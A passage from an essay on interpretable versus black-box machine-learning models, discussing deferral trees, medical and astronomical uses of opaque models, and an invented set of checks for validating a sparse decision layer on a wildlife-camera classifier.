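Making a readable model as accurate as a black box often requires a specialist to build knowledge of the subject into it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* examines a field where specialists' time already limits progress. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes, collected data in 2017 and used it to publish the first image of a black hole's shadow in 2019. Images of the same black hole published in 2024 and 2025 used data from 2018 and 2021. The array observes for about a week a year, and a planned extension would observe for about three months a year and later all year round. Astronomers who spent a year making an imaging algorithm readable would fall further behind with the data.

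A bank, by contrast, can use one credit scorecard for millions of decisions, so a few months of expert work add little to the cost of each. Readable models are therefore easiest to justify where a task stays the same for years and many people depend on the result. Researchers who publish readable models should also report who built them and how long it took, since readers can't otherwise tell whether another team would have the people and time to do the same.

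### Sending only the hard cases to a black box

A team doesn't have to use the same model for every case. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, study trees that handle the easy cases and defer the rest to a black box. Each leaf of the tree (a group of cases that give the same answers to its questions) predicts yes, predicts no or defers. Training looks for a low value of

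$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{share of cases deferred}$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of deferring. Suppose a leaf contains 100 past loan applicants, 70 of whom repaid. If the leaf predicts repayment for everyone, it makes 30 mistakes, while the black box makes 12. With $\lambda = 0.1$, deferring costs 12 + 10 = 22, which is less than 30, so the leaf defers. With $\lambda = 0.2$, deferring costs 32, and the leaf makes the prediction itself.

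Varying $\lambda$ produces a curve of accuracy against the share of cases deferred, which shows how much accuracy on a task depends on the black box. Schwartz and colleagues averaged such results over 15 tabular datasets. When the tree had to handle at least a quarter of the training cases, the combined model was right 85% to 86% of the time. When it had to handle at least three quarters, the figure was 83% to 84%. Having the readable tree decide more cases lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the training method. The benchmark reduced each continuous variable to whether it was above or below its median, so the drop could be different on the full data.

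A team can try the idea with standard software, because the simplest training method did about as well on these datasets as two methods that account for deferral from the start. The simple method trains an ordinary tree with CART and only then decides which leaves should defer. Schwartz and colleagues prove a limit that helps explain this result. Suppose the black box is equally accurate in every region of the data, and the ordinary tree has the lowest error rate $R$ that any tree can reach without deferring. Using another tree can then improve the combined model by at most $R(1-2R)$. If $R$ is 10%, the limit is 8 points, and it never exceeds 12.5. The average differences between methods were much smaller, under one point on the main score.

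Schwartz and colleagues also put such a tree on top of a concept model for the 200 bird species, in place of a small neural network with about 60,000 parameters. The tree used yes-or-no concepts and passed difficult photographs to an ordinary image network. It matched the original concept model's accuracy while classifying 57% of the photographs itself. For those photographs, anyone can follow the path from concepts to species, but the concepts still come from an opaque network that may have based them on the wrong part of the bird.

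The share of cases deferred probably overstates the need for a black box, since a more accurate readable model might handle more of them. It also doesn't show who is affected. If a lender's tree deferred mostly young applicants with short credit histories, they would be the ones refused loans without an explanation. The lender could at least discover this by reading the tree, which includes the rule for deferring.

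### Is accuracy enough in medicine?

In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but can't explain its decisions, and a physician who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain every decision. The researchers expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool. Choosing the physician instead would mean 130 more mistakes per 1,000 patients.

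In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy, as Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood, but patients benefited from both drugs. Trusting an explanation can also do harm. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because of a theory of cancer recurrence that clinical trials later showed to be false.

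*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* replies that a diagnostic model may be less like a drug than an x-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because people want to control how it can fail. A study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues shows what such a failure might look like. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. In the data they did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because its predictions were correct there. In a readable model, a doctor could have spotted the negative weight on asthma before it affected any patient.

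London could answer that the network needed to be validated for the decision it would inform, and a trial of sending patients home might well have exposed the fault. But it would have done so by harming patients. Reading the model before running a trial takes little effort and is a sensible precaution even for someone who trusts only trials.

Hatherley and colleagues also object that an accurate model doesn't guarantee healthier patients. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, though that could change once a black box had a good record. Their stronger point is that patients receive the decision of a doctor who has seen the model's output, not the output itself. Fazelpour makes the same objection to London. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a black box is wrong about eight of 100 patients. The doctor corrects one of its mistakes and wrongly overrules it once, so eight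 decisions are still wrong. A readable model is wrong about ten, but the doctor can see where it goes wrong, corrects four mistakes and wrongly overrules it once. That leaves seven wrong decisions, so patients get better care with the less accurate model.

Doctors might not catch those extra mistakes. In the experiments with apartment prices, people who could see a model's weights were less likely to notice its large errors. A trial that gave some doctors the black box and others the readable model could provide the concrete assurance London asked for. Until hospitals run such trials, neither side can claim to know which model is safer.

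Some medical decisions call for reasons however accurate the prediction is. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fairness demands an explanation when hospitals allocate scarce resources. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) reports that a major cause of disputes over whether further treatment is pointless is a lack of openness about what doctors expect and whether the real motive is rationing. A family that suspects rationing is unlikely to accept an unexplained score, though the paper allows that greater accuracy might compensate.

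The philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned in 2020 whether interpretability is the right aim. Fazelpour draws on her work to argue that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as safety or trust, and that the standard technical measures may not serve those ends. In one study he cites, people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had made them. So a team should say what it wants interpretability for and test that directly. If it wants safety across hospitals, testing a model on data from many hospitals may achieve more than simplifying it. If it wants patients to be able to contest decisions, they need to know the reasons, which more testing won't provide.

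### Opaque models in research

A scientist can get an idea from an opaque model and then justify it in some other way. Duede gives an example from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots but had no precise conjecture. They trained a network to predict one algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so a link probably existed. They then measured how sensitive the network's predictions were to each geometric property. The three that affected the predictions most led them to a conjecture and eventually to a theorem with an ordinary proof, which doesn't rely on the network.

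The sensitivity measurements were a post hoc explanation, but Rudin's objection to such explanations matters little here. If the measurements had led the mathematicians to the wrong properties, they would have lost some time but would not have proved anything false.

Duede doesn't extend this tolerance to cases where the network's output is itself the finding, or the basis of a high-stakes decision. He thinks justifying the output in those cases will usually require access to the network's reasoning. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* is more permissive, arguing that astronomers can trust an opaque method if they train it on data covering a wide range of possibilities, keep track of the biases they introduce, and first test it on problems that other methods have already solved. On new problems, its results should agree with those of independent methods. Where such checks exist, the paper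 argues, there is little need to push for interpretable methods.

One of its examples is a search for asteroid trails in the archive of the Hubble telescope. Volunteers marked 1,488 trails, which researchers used to train an opaque classifier. The classifier then found 2,487 more, of which scientists confirmed 1,701, or 68%. Checking the candidates by eye kept the false ones out of the results, whatever the classifier's reasons for choosing them. (It could not reveal the trails that the classifier had missed.)

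Opacity is a bigger problem when a model fails its tests. In another of the paper's examples, a network learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, often to within about 10%. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation program, and because the network was opaque, researchers could not easily tell what it had learned from the first program's galaxies. Opacity matters less in astronomy because mistakes there seldom hurt anyone and other methods can check the result. A court that acts on a risk score has no such check on the prediction for an individual defendant, and the paper accepts that there are good reasons to prefer interpretable models in such cases.

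### Building readable models or explaining existing ones

In statements from 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly agree that a readable model is preferable when it is equally good, but they disagree about how often one is available. Ramachandram and colleagues advise data scientists to build interpretable models "whenever performance requirements allow", and want regulators to encourage this as the preferred approach. They warn that explaining a black box afterwards can give people misplaced confidence in it. They also say some low-stakes applications need no explanation.

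Schwartz and colleagues object that popular explanation methods, including SHAP, come with no guarantee. Suppose SHAP attributes a refused loan to two late payments. The applicant can't conclude that someone else with two late payments would also be refused, because nobody knows how far from this one case the explanation holds. A path through a decision tree does support this kind of conclusion, since everyone who follows the same path gets the same prediction.

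Gao and colleagues are much more pessimistic than Guide Labs about building readable language models at the largest scale. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because Gao's team tried to make the whole network readable, while Guide Labs tried to do this only for the end of the network.

The choice between designing an interpretable model and analysing an existing one often depends on who controls the training. A hospital that commissions an x-ray classifier can ask for a sparse decision layer or a concept layer. An outside auditor who examines a company's chatbot has to work with the model as it is. Both need evidence that the resulting explanation of the model is true.

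### Five checks for a deep network

Many of the network studies discussed so far had problems because the researchers left out a comparison. An invented example shows which comparisons to include. A wildlife agency uses a ResNet-50 with 2,048 learned features to sort forest-camera photographs into 40 species, and the network is right 90% of the time. The agency fits a sparse decision layer and wants to claim that its staff can now see why the network labels an animal a wolf.

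Researchers should report accuracy at several levels of sparsity, because a single figure can be misleading, and should do this with both the original feature extractor and a retrained one. As a control, they should also replace the learned features with random mixtures of them and refit the sparse decision layer.

| Features per species | Extractor unchanged | Extractor retrained | Random mixtures |
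|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 90% | – | 90% |
| 50 | 89% | 90% | 84% |
| 20 | 87% | 89% | 76% |
| 5 | 74% | 88% | 58% |

Someone could report from this table that using only five features per species lowers accuracy by two points or by sixteen. Both figures are correct, but the two-point drop is for a new network with different features. The agency chooses 20 features per species and leaves the extractor unchanged so that it can compare the sparse and dense layers directly. With 20 features, the real features beat the random mixtures by 11 points. If the random mixtures had reached 86%, the agency would have had little reason to think that the individual features mattered.

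Next, the agency should report its claims about the decision layer separately from its labels for the features. The claims are exact if the agency runs the sparse version, whereas a label such as "snow" is only a hypothesis.

The labels also need a control. Staff study example photographs for each feature, then say which of two new photographs activates it more. The new photographs should cover the feature's full range of activation, because labels that fit the extremes often fail in the middle. Suppose staff are right 80% of the time, and 65% of the time when the agency repeats the exercise on a network with random weights. Guessing gives 50%, so half of the improvement over guessing doesn't depend on anything the network learned. Staff may be noticing which photographs are brighter.

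The fourth check is whether the list of features helps people predict the network's answers. The network is right 90% of the time, so anyone who can recognise the animals will predict its answers about 90% of the time without looking at the list. The agency should therefore test staff on photographs of wolves and dogs for which the network is right half the time and mistakes one animal for the other the rest of the time. Naming the animal correctly then predicts the network's answer only 50% of the time, so if staff reach 68% with the list, it has helped them. Asking whether the explanation looks sensible would be a poor substitute. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which experts trusted explanations that matched what they already believed, whether or not these described the model correctly.

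Finally, the agency should take 200 photographs of wolves in snow that both versions of the network label correctly, and paint out the snow. As a control, it should paint out an equal area of tree trunks. This is a better test than setting the snow feature to zero in the last layer, which would only confirm the arithmetic.

| Result, out of 200 photographs | Snow removed | Trunks removed |
|---|---|---|
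| Snow feature falls by more than half | 180 | 20 |
| Sparse network no longer says "wolf" | 60 | 10 |
| Dense network no longer says "wolf" | 24 | 8 |

The label "snow" passes this test. The agency runs a similar test on a feature labelled "pointed ears". Covering the ears sharply lowers the feature's value in 90 photographs, but covering an equal area of the animal's side does so in 84, so the agency should drop the label.

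Removing the snow changes the sparse network's answer in 50 photographs (25%) and the dense network's in 16 (8%), after subtracting the control. If the agency still runs the dense network, it should report the 8%. Whichever network it runs, it can collect more photographs of wolves on bare ground, retrain the network and repeat the test.
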